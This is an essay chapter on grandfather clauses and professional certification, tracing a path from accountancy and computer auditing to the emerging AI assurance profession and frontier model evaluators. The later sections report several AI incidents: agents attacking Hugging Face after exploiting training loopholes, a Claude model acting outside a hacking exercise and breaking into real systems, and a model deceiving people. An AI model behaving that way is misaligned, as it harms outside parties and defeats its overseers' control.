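*c* > (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *h*

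where *c* is the cost of the new device, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of an accident with the old and new devices, and *h* is the harm. If the harm is large enough, the exemption should end. In Shavell's second example, an accident would cost $900,000, and a $22,000 device cuts the risk from 7 to 4 per cent. The reduction in risk is now worth $27,000, so the firm should replace its device. If the switch also involved $8,000 of disruption, the total cost would be $30,000 and the exemption would be efficient again.

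Shavell treats training as a durable precaution, like a device. An experienced accountant who has to take a three-year course loses income and gains only the knowledge she did not already have. The argument for exemption does not cover precautions that people must repeat, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, because past inspections do not make the next one less burdensome. A profession could therefore reasonably excuse its founders from a new degree requirement, but not from a new rule about how many samples to take or which gifts to refuse.

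The case for an exemption is weaker when no standard existed before, as is usual for a founding cohort. A factory without any pollution equipment would get the full benefit of installing some. Shavell says an exemption may still make sense if refitting an old factory costs much more than equipping a new one. An examination would have placed little burden on New York's accountants in 1896, since they could sit it while they continued to practise. But experience may have already taught many of them what it tested, in which case sitting it would have achieved little.

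Shavell also warns that an exemption can attract people who want to enter the profession before the rules change. American accounting students did this before the 150-hour rule took effect. Setting the cut-off date before the law passes, as New York did by requiring a year of prior practice, largely prevents this.

The model assumes that the state sets the rule to minimise the total cost to society. In most of the professions described so far, practitioners wrote their own exemption or lobbied for it. They would have wanted it whether or not it met Shavell's test, so the popularity of grandfather clauses is weak evidence that the clauses are efficient.

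### How long founders keep a majority

An exemption also affects who controls a profession, and simple arithmetic can give a rough idea of how long the effect lasts. Suppose that in a hypothetical profession 1,000 founders enter without an examination, 60 examined members join at the end of each year, and 4 per cent of all members leave annually.

After *t* years, the number of founders is

*F* = 1,000 × 0.96^*t*

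The newest 60 entrants are all still members, 96 per cent of the previous year's remain, and so on. The number of entrants is therefore

*E* = 60 × (1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … + 0.96^(*t* − 1)) = 1,500 × (1 − 0.96^*t*)

The founders lose their majority when *F* = *E*:

2,500 × 0.96^*t* = 1,500, so 0.96^*t* = 0.6 and *t* = ln 0.6 ÷ ln 0.96 ≈ 12.5 years

Now suppose that only people with ten years' membership can hold office. The entrants who qualify are those who joined at least ten years ago and have not left:

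*E*₁₀ = 1,500 × (0.96^10 − 0.96^*t*)

Setting this equal to the number of founders gives

2,500 × 0.96^*t* = 1,500 × 0.96^10, so 0.96^(*t* − 10) = 0.6 and *t* ≈ 22.5 years

By then, 399 of the profession's roughly 1,300 members are founders. They make up 31 per cent of the membership but still half of those who can hold office, so a seniority rule that sounds neutral can keep them in charge for another decade.

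The number of entrants matters a great deal.

| Entrants a year | Founders are a majority of members for | Founders are a majority of those eligible for office for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 20.8 years | 30.8 years |
| 51 | 14.2 years | 24.2 years |
| 60 | 12.5 years | 22.5 years |
| 120 | 7.0 years | 17.0 years |

A 15 per cent cut in recruitment (the row with 51 entrants), about the size of the fall in CPA candidates under the 150-hour rule, prolongs the founders' majority by less than two years. Ratcheting would have to halve recruitment to prolong it by about eight years.

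The calculation assumes that founders and entrants leave at the same rate. But founders are usually older, and if 6 per cent of them left each year, they would lose their majority after about ten and a half years. American accountants certified by waiver probably lost theirs even sooner, because the number of CPAs grew about twentyfold between 1900 and 1920.

A majority of founders also matters only if founders vote together and entrants would vote differently. Entrants who learned the work from founders and passed an examination founders wrote may keep the founders' rules without being pressured to.

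These studies cannot test that possibility because they do not measure norms, the shared ideas about what counts as good work or misconduct. Census records show what an accountant earned, but not whether she would report a client's fraud or how many invoices she thought she should check. Redbird suggests that licensing lets an occupation's leaders define the proper way to practise, which may discourage experiments, but she lists this as an effect that researchers have yet to study. In her dissertation, *The new institutionalism of occupations*, she argues that licensing can change an occupation's culture as well as its pay.

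Researchers could study norms by comparing examination papers and disciplinary rulings across states whose founders kept control for different lengths of time. One natural comparison is between the early accountancy examining boards of New York, where all the members were accountants, and Maryland, where half were lawyers.

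## From computer auditors to AI auditors: certificates and registers, 1978 to 2026

Computer auditors check whether the systems that hold an organisation's records are accurate and secure. No law has required a licence for this work, but many employers now expect auditors to hold a private certificate that dates from 1978. ISACA, the association that issues it, has since created a certificate for auditors of AI systems, and only people who already hold certain older credentials may take the examination.

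### Two days in June 1979

A group of computer auditors incorporated the Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association in Los Angeles in 1969. According to ISACA's timeline, most of the board resigned in 1971 and the association came to a standstill until new leaders revived it the next year. Companies took more interest in checking their computer records after 1973, when it emerged that Equity Funding, an American insurer, had invented thousands of policies. By 1976 the association had 1,500 members and one full-time employee, Marian King, who worked in a bedroom of her house near Chicago.

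In 1978 the association introduced the credential now called Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA). Practitioners could get it without an examination if they applied by June 1979. ISACA's *Making the Mark* recounts that John Lainhart, the director of certification, was on the phone to King that month when he heard a "blood-curdling yell" as a mailman dragged bags of applications to her house. Two thirds of the applications arrived in the last two days.

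The first examination took place in 1981, when more than 200 people earned the certificate. All earlier holders had been exempt. The late rush suggests that many applicants wanted the certificate mainly because it was about to become harder to get, though some may just have put off the paperwork. None of them could know whether employers would ever ask for it, but filling in a form was an easy way to prepare in case they did.

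The exempted holders were soon a small minority. By 2010, 75,000 people had earned the certificate (Jacob, *ISACA Certifies 1,000th CRISC*, 2010). By 2023, the total was more than 189,000 (SC Media, *2023 SC Awards finalists best professional certification program*, 2023).

### An exemption as a launch offer

Information security specialists followed a similar path. In 1989 several of their groups formed the organisation now called ISC2. In 1992 they agreed on a "Common Body of Knowledge", a statement of what a security professional should know, and in 1994 they launched the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) certificate. ISC2's *30 year anniversary of CISSP* (2024) reports that nearly 50 people earned it in the first year and that more than 165,000 held it thirty years later.

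Both organisations later created more certificates and often introduced them with an exemption. ISACA did so for its Certified Information Security Manager (CISM) certificate, according to IT World Canada's *New security certification launched*, and again in 2010 for its risk management certificate, CRISC. Help Net Security's *(ISC)2 Offers Grandfathering Process For Advanced Architecture And Management Certifications* (2004) describes how ISC2 let CISSP holders apply for two advanced certificates by writing essays about their experience.

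| Certificate | Who could skip the examination | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA | Existing computer auditors | Until June 1979 |
| CISM | People with 8 years in information security and 5 in management | Until the end of 2003 |
| ISC2's architecture and management certificates | CISSP holders with 4 years in security, including 2 in the specialism | May to December 2004 |
| CRISC | People with 8 years' experience, including 6 in the certificate's subjects | April 2010 to March 2011 |

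These terms were stricter than New York's in 1896, which required little more than a year in practice. Ordinary CISM candidates needed five years' experience, so three extra years in security and two extra in management in effect replaced the examination.

The usual defences of a grandfather clause don't fit these later exemptions well. As with the CPA title, nobody had to hold the new certificate to keep working. ISACA also had plenty of examined people to set the questions, since tens of thousands of computer auditors had passed its earlier examination by 2010. A better explanation is that employers have little use for a new certificate until a fair number of people hold it. ISACA had issued 1,000 CRISC certificates by September 2010, nine months before the first examination. Its "early-bird" deadline also suggests a sales campaign more than a transition.

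Liebowitz and Margolis's landowner would have paid early tenants to settle on his site. Certification bodies did better, because early applicants paid them. ISC2 charged $450 to process an exempt application, and ISACA charged a fee too. The EC-Council, another security certification body, grants a junior title to experienced people without an examination, then credits their fee towards the examination for the senior title if they attempt it within nine months.

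An organization that sells a certificate also has a reason to end its exam exemption on time, because employers would stop trusting a title that anyone with enough years of experience could buy. Exemplar Global, which certifies auditors, still tells applicants on its help page *Can I be certified without examination, "grandfathered"?* that its exemption ended in June 1990. New York's legislature, which did not have to sell its certificate, reopened the accountants' waiver years after the deadline.

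### How the certificates became hard to avoid

ISC2 objected to ISACA's move into security management. In November 2002 it published an unsigned statement that its own certificate already covered the subject, according to eWeek's *Security Cert Provider Cries Foul* (2002). Bob Johnston, who managed credentials at ISC2, said security staff were dismayed because they expected to have to pay both organisations to satisfy their clients. Leslie Macartney, who chaired ISACA's new certification board, replied that its candidates would have to document management experience as well as pass a test. Her point about experience was fair, but ISACA was waiving the test for the most experienced applicants.

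ISC2 had reason to defend its position. David Foote, a consultant who studied technology pay, told eWeek that companies looking for a security manager "will demand the CISSP", and that anyone without it needed a lot of experience. He estimated that the certificate brought a median bonus of 10 per cent of base pay. Only about 15,000 people were due to hold it by the end of that year. Employers could apparently use the certificate to sort applicants even though few people held it, once they believed that good candidates would have it.

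Employers used CISA in the same way. A director at The Home Depot, an American retailer, told ISACA that her company wanted its computer auditors to hold the certificate. ISACA chose that example for publicity, but the company's motive is believable, since a manager hiring a computer auditor may not know enough to test a candidate's skills.

The US Department of Defense then turned this preference into a rule. Its *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005) required everyone who protected its computer systems, including soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, to hold a certificate from an approved list. Long service did not permanently exempt anyone, because managers could waive the rule only under severe constraints and for no more than six months.

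The list had 13 certificates from five organisations. The department accepted CISA for the most senior technical posts, CISM for the most senior management posts, and CISSP for both. The manual gave CISA's name as "Certified Information Security Auditor" instead of "Certified Information Systems Auditor", so its drafters may not have known the certificate well. The department controlled the list through a council of government employees but left the examinations to private bodies.

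This was a hiring rule, not a licence, but the difference mattered little to someone who had spent a career on military networks. The department accepted several certificates for each level, which let both ISC2 and ISACA prosper. Naming only one might have driven out its rivals. Johnston's warning that people would need two certificates did not come true there, since most posts required one from the list, although technical staff also needed a certificate for their operating system.

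The department also required each certificate to be accredited within two years under ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people. ISC2 was already prepared. Its *Why CISSP is the gold standard* (2024) says that CISSP had by then been accredited for 20 years. A new competitor would have had to build a scheme that met the standard and persuade the council before it could sell to anyone who needed a certificate for a defence job. The number of CISSP holders grew about elevenfold between 2002 and 2024, but demand for security staff was rising everywhere, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the department's rule caused.

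The Department of Defense's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023) replaced the rule in February 2023, after 17 years. In general, staff no longer need a certificate, because they can qualify through a degree or an approved training course instead. The department lists a certificate only if it covers at least 70 per cent of the core tasks and knowledge for a job, and only after an outside review and a vote by the department's board. ISACA announced in *CISA and CISM recognized as approved qualifications for DoD cyber workforce* that both certificates had qualified again.

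The 2023 manual also has a fairly demanding grandfather clause. Civilian employees who were already in post can offer experience in place of a suitable degree, course or certificate. A supervisor or a qualified senior colleague must nominate them, and a small team then judges whether they have shown the same 70 per cent of core tasks and knowledge. They must still complete an assessment on the job. The clause excludes contractors, who must qualify before they start work. These employees have to show what they learned, whereas most founding cohorts described so far had only to prove how long they had worked.

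### Who may take the AI audit examination

ISACA launched its certificate for AI auditors, Advanced in AI Audit, in 2025. It has no grandfather clause, so everyone has to pass the examination. The older professions exert their influence before the examination, through the rule on who may register for it.

At first ISACA accepted three credentials: its own CISA, the internal auditors' certificate and the American CPA. ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* then added accountancy qualifications from Australia, Canada, Japan and a British-based international body. *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* now lists 16 credentials, including those held by the chartered accountants of England and Wales and the national accountants of Nigeria. CISA holders qualify automatically, while holders of the others must also work in computer auditing or advice.

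An accountant who advises companies on their computer systems can therefore take the examination, but an engineer who has spent five years testing language models must first earn a credential in auditing or accountancy. Someone who posted a form to Marian King in June 1979 could also take it if they had kept their certificate active for the 46 years since.

The restriction has a reasonable purpose. ISACA designed the certificate for experienced auditors, who should already know how to gather evidence, record it and resist a client's pressure. Those habits take longer to learn than the contents of a review manual. But research by the British government and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for data science and AI, found that auditing how a company governs its AI requires leadership and a grasp of strategy, while testing the systems requires deeper technical knowledge. So ISACA's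 entry rule suits governance auditors much better than testers.

The rule also passes on the older professions' exclusions. Very few American CPAs are Black, so a certificate that draws its candidates from CPAs starts with the same imbalance. ISACA did not create that imbalance, and the other credentials it accepts may make the candidates more diverse.

ISACA's companion certificate in AI security has an even shorter list of qualifying credentials. ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?* limits it to people who hold CISM or CISSP. CISSP belongs to ISC2, which in 2002 had accused ISACA of confusing the market. Each new certificate gives people another reason to keep paying for the older one it requires, and in this case that applies to CISSP holders as well as CISM holders.

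The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) chose open entry for its AI governance certificate, so a lawyer, an engineer or a recent graduate can take the examination. That avoids the inherited restrictions but leaves the examination as the only check on candidates. The certificate shows employers that a holder understands AI law and governance, but not whether the holder has ever audited anything. Neither this certificate nor ISACA's is a licence, but if a large public buyer required ISACA's and accepted no alternative, ISACA's entry rule would start to affect people who had never chosen to join it.

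### Certifying the certifiers

Companies that make or use AI can also obtain AI certificates. The company first sets up a management system, meaning the policies and procedures it uses to control its AI work. A certification body audits that system against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. An accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that the certification body is competent.

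Bodies that certify management systems of any kind follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know. Unlike ISACA's rules, these standards control quality by requiring the certification body to show that its audit teams are competent. It can do that with people who hold no particular personal certificate, so the engineer whom ISACA turns away could still join such a team.

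In September 2025, according to UKAS, seven certification bodies were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and another 12 were applying. UKAS staff were watching them carry out audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. One of the seven is LRQA, which began as the quality assurance arm of Lloyd's Register. Most applicants are established inspection and certification companies, so among certification bodies too, AI assurance draws its first practitioners from older trades.

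A certificate of this kind confirms that a company has sound procedures for managing AI, not that anyone has tested a particular model and found it safe. Other organisations examine the most capable models, often on terms they negotiate with the developers.

### Three routes for Britain

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 3 September 2025, is the most deliberate attempt so far to design an AI assurance profession. It estimated that 524 companies in Britain sold AI assurance, employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It also estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if obstacles to the use of AI were removed.

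The government called the quality of the services on sale "currently unclear", and it found no certificate in AI assurance skills from a UKAS-accredited body. It cited research by the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, which suggested that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Assurance firms reported that clients would not give them enough information, sometimes to protect trade secrets and sometimes because nobody had agreed what an assessor needs to see.

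The department considered three ways to raise quality.

| Route | What would carry the credential | Main drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professionalisation | An individual practitioner | Depends on training that barely exists; the limits of the occupation are unclear |
| Process certification | A method, such as a test for bias | Standards are new and practice is still changing; slow and costly for small firms |
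| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Firms offer very different services, and few standards exist to judge them by |

The department chose professionalisation for the near term. A certificate for a process could imply agreement on best practice that does not exist, and would be hard to update as methods improved. The department pointed to a certification scheme for secure computer products that typically takes six months to a year and that many firms avoid because of the cost. Accreditation had similar problems, though the department supported UKAS's work on management systems.

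These are good reasons to delay the other two routes, but some of them also count against professionalisation. It is difficult to write exam questions about methods that are still in dispute. The roadmap partly accepts this. It says that nobody yet knows exactly which mix of skills an assurance professional needs, and warns that it "may be premature" to set up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately. It therefore proposes first developing a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills, and a map of the information that assessors need. Certification or registration would come later, probably starting with AI auditing, which the roadmap describes as relatively mature.

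The department's model for this was cyber security, where the UK Cyber Security Council, set up to create common professional standards, has written a framework for judging practitioners' competence across specialisms. The roadmap also says a future AI scheme should consider existing certificates in cyber security, data science, internal auditing and privacy, and how they could help people move into AI assurance. That is sensible, since people with these certificates have useful skills, but it could also lead to a list of acceptable older credentials much like ISACA's.

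None of the roadmap's actions concerns who selects and pays the assessor. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is a serious gap, because better-qualified AI auditors might still have reason to please the companies that hire them.

### Who sits on the consortium

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, for an initial period of one year. The department convened it and BCS, the chartered institute for information technology, leads it. According to BCS, it has eight founding members:

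- BCS
- UKAS
- the British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and also sells certification
- the National Physical Laboratory, the national centre for measurement
- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI
- the Chartered Quality Institute, a professional body for quality managers and auditors
- Adam Leon Smith, an independent expert
- Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, also an independent expert

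Other organisations are observers, and an industry advisory group led by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, contributes the views of business. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says that it will bring in the companies that build assurance tools and those that buy AI. Specialist AI assurance firms, whose people have the most to gain from an exemption, can therefore advise, but so far none has a core seat. In New York in 1896, by contrast, practising accountants helped to draft the law and then examined the candidates.

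However, the core members have interests of their own. BCS already runs professional registers and recommends that AI practitioners be required to register, ideally with chartered status. That goes well beyond the voluntary scheme the government asked for. BCS also said that the roadmap reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. BSI's certification business was among the seven bodies seeking accreditation from UKAS, and UKAS would gain work from a larger market in certificates.

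BCS is also the best represented. Emma McGuigan, the chair, is a BCS fellow, and so are both independent experts. The vice-chair, Sharron Gunn, is the chief executive of BCS and a chartered accountant. The government needed an organisation that knew how to run a professional register, and few do. But no core member represents insurers or investors, who increasingly rely on AI assurance. Lloyd's Register, by contrast, gave underwriters a third of the seats on its committee after the merger of 1834.

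BCS lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Workstream | Due in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what AI assurance professionals should know and be able to do |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registering people who follow it |
| Information access | Requirements for the information that assessors need from clients |
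| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on data standards and on making the British framework compatible with others |
| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on later steps towards a recognised profession |

In September 2025 the government's roadmap proposed that the code and the skills framework come first and a certification or registration scheme follow. By June 2026 registration had been brought forward, and the process for it was due in the same year as both. The change is practical because a code that nobody has signed is hard to enforce, and BCS describes a register as a likely way to show who follows the code. But a register needs a rule for admission, and the consortium may have to write that rule before employers and practitioners have had time to try the skills framework.

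The workstream on building the profession is supposed to consider whether people should be certified or registered, and whether the profession should include staff who check their own employer's systems. The consortium is not neutral on all of these open questions. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* says the consortium will also "advocate for the AI assurance profession and its adoption".

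### The code and register so far

On 24 September 2026 Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, told a conference in Edinburgh that AI assurance had reached the stage at which other fields had created professional standards. She referred to an incident in July in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said that four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*).

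The survey is some evidence of demand, although people who join a professional body probably like credentials more than most people do. The attack is weaker support for a register. The agents had exploited loopholes in the systems OpenAI used to train them, and even a certified auditor could not have found those loopholes without access to the systems, so the consortium's work on information access may matter more than its register.

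A few days later, techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a progress review meeting, described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way. It said the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026), the programme for a conference on 2 December, counted the consortium among the country's new institutions and listed as an open question whether AI assurance is the way to build trust.

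The consortium does not appear to have published a draft code, rules for the register or an exemption for existing practitioners by early December 2026. By the end of its first year, in June 2027, its registration process should make clear what, if anything, the roughly 12,500 people already working in British AI assurance will have to prove before they can join.

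## Who checks AI systems, and on what terms, 2021 to 2026

While Britain's consortium works on its register, others are already auditing AI systems, either because a law requires it or because a developer has invited them. In December 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that screens job candidates. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws to mandate an independent audit of an algorithm for bias. The law doesn't require auditors to have any particular training.

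### Anyone independent can audit a hiring tool

An employer must also post a summary of the audit online and warn candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, and penalties start at $500, according to N'dure in *NYC Local Law 144*.

The department's rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, cannot work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and cannot have a significant financial interest in either. The rules do not require a degree, an examination, experience or registration. They also do not treat the audit fee as a financial interest, so the employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

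The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor works out the share of candidates the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group it selects most often. Suppose a tool puts forward 120 of 300 men (40 per cent) and 60 of 200 women (30 per cent). The ratio for women is:

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer that publishes 0.75 keep using the tool.

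In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output more than on anything else, and employers judge that for themselves. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also avoid publishing it by deciding that the law did not apply.

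Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, also from 2024. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). He called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according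 to a summary of his findings reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate, and that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

An entry examination for auditors would probably not have helped much, because most of the employers had published no audit and the city was making little effort to find the missing audits.

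### Who examines the most capable models

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, deal with a much smaller group of assessors. Four organisations show the range, although the last one studies auditing and does not carry out audits.

| | Who pays for it | Who lets it in | What it has examined | Where its founders or early leaders came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
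| METR | Foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute | The developer | Unreleased models, internal risk reports, monitoring systems | A research nonprofit; its founder had worked at OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The developer | Models before and after release, sometimes with safeguards off | Universities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Apollo Research | Philanthropic grants at first | The developer | Unreleased models, mainly for signs of deception | Academic and independent safety research |
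| AVERI | Foundations, investors and some AI company employees | Not applicable | Methods and standards for audits | OpenAI |

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has published the most about its terms. It has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to the developers' models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost any one company's goodwill. The client-pays model has therefore not taken hold in this part of AI assurance, but each developer still decides whether to give METR access. The Gujarat experiment stopped plants from both choosing and paying their auditors, while METR's arrangement removes only the payment.

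SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges points out that METR's free use of Anthropic's models is worth a great deal of money, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes. He also notes that METR has about 35 employees, according to what it has told the press, while Anthropic has thousands. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

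Free access seems the least worrying of these points, since METR does not depend on it for income. The social ties are harder to dismiss. Rules for financial auditors restrict family and financial links with clients, while METR discloses its conflicts but no outside body judges them. However, few people know how to examine a frontier model, and many of them learned by working with the people who build them, so an evaluator with no such ties might not know what to look for.

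The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does not depend on donors or developers for money. But no British law requires developers to hand over unreleased models, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements. The government has also signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, hoping to attract investment and use AI in public services, which gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

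The institute has nevertheless published findings that embarrassed a developer and itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this on 4 August 2026 and no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic published its own analysis in October, alongside a further report from the institute.

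Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn started in London in 2023, advised Anthropic in 2025 not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people too readily. The public learned of this advice from Anthropic's report on the finished model. When Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it had access only to summaries of the model's reasoning. Apollo and the British institute have both published less than METR about whether a developer can edit or block their findings.

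### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. METR reviewed that section in October.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states its terms at the top. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR clarified some wording and improved a method but changed none of its conclusions.

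METR had seen more a year earlier. In its first review of this kind, in October 2025, it read redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, then obtained further unpublished evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). Access therefore depended on what the two organisations had agreed for each review, and did not simply grow with time.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

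METR's judgement relied partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could share this impression with readers but not the examples behind it. Readers had to trust METR, much as subscribers who could not inspect a hull themselves trusted the first ship surveyors.

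METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in the spring on a different section of Anthropic's February report. That section argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the models, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research.

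Anthropic planned to correct its report after seeing these criticisms. METR therefore published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the expected revision, and recommended the review of the original to readers. Publishing both is a useful precaution, because the public never learns what the company got wrong if an assessor reviews only the corrected version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, went further. It covers the August report's section on automated research, and METR had access to the internal report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to challenge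 Anthropic on the threshold.

In all three of these 2026 reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but questioned the evidence or reasoning behind it. METR may have been right to accept the conclusions, since the models had not caused a catastrophe. But nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous. A listed company is in serious trouble with the SEC if an auditor refuses to approve its accounts, whereas METR's criticism has no automatic consequence for a developer.

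### Laptops, desks and no veto

Anthropic changed the terms on 15 October 2026, five days before the misalignment review came out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site Internetua, reports that the six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

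| | Review of 20 October | Review of 5 November | Team inside Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What METR could see | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see |
| What Anthropic could do to the text | Veto it or remove any part | Remove any non-public information | Remove only a few kinds of information agreed in advance |
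| What METR could say about removals | It reported that there were none | That Anthropic had made them, and whether they mattered | Whether it thought them justified |

The categories in the last column include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers can therefore learn that METR objects, which makes it riskier for Anthropic to use the categories as an excuse to remove material.

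Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges rightly rejects the comparison. Bank examiners work for an agency that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic could end METR's access, although it would then have to explain why.

Anthropic's earlier work with METR had already helped in a way that neither side seems to have planned, because preparing transcripts for METR led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the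 company noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Besides METR, Anthropic is working with two other outside evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets these criteria less well than METR does. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, so it sells services that depend on the product it is now evaluating. Arthur Andersen had a comparable problem at Enron, where it earned more from other work than from the audit.

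### AVERI's four levels

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, aims to make such differences easy to see. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, launched it in January 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that AVERI is a think tank and does not seek audit clients. He expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do the audits.

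By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund a staff of 14 for two years. Unlike METR, it accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried". Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, insures businesses against failures of AI agents, so it would benefit from reliable audits. Marine underwriters paid for the first ship register for the same reason.

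*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026), a paper with 47 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. The Decoder reports that this roughly matches current practice, with limited testing and restricted access. At each higher level, auditors get more access and cover more of the company's work, as a chart in *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* shows. At AAL-4, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. This level is intended for international treaties, under which rival governments would need to rely on the result.

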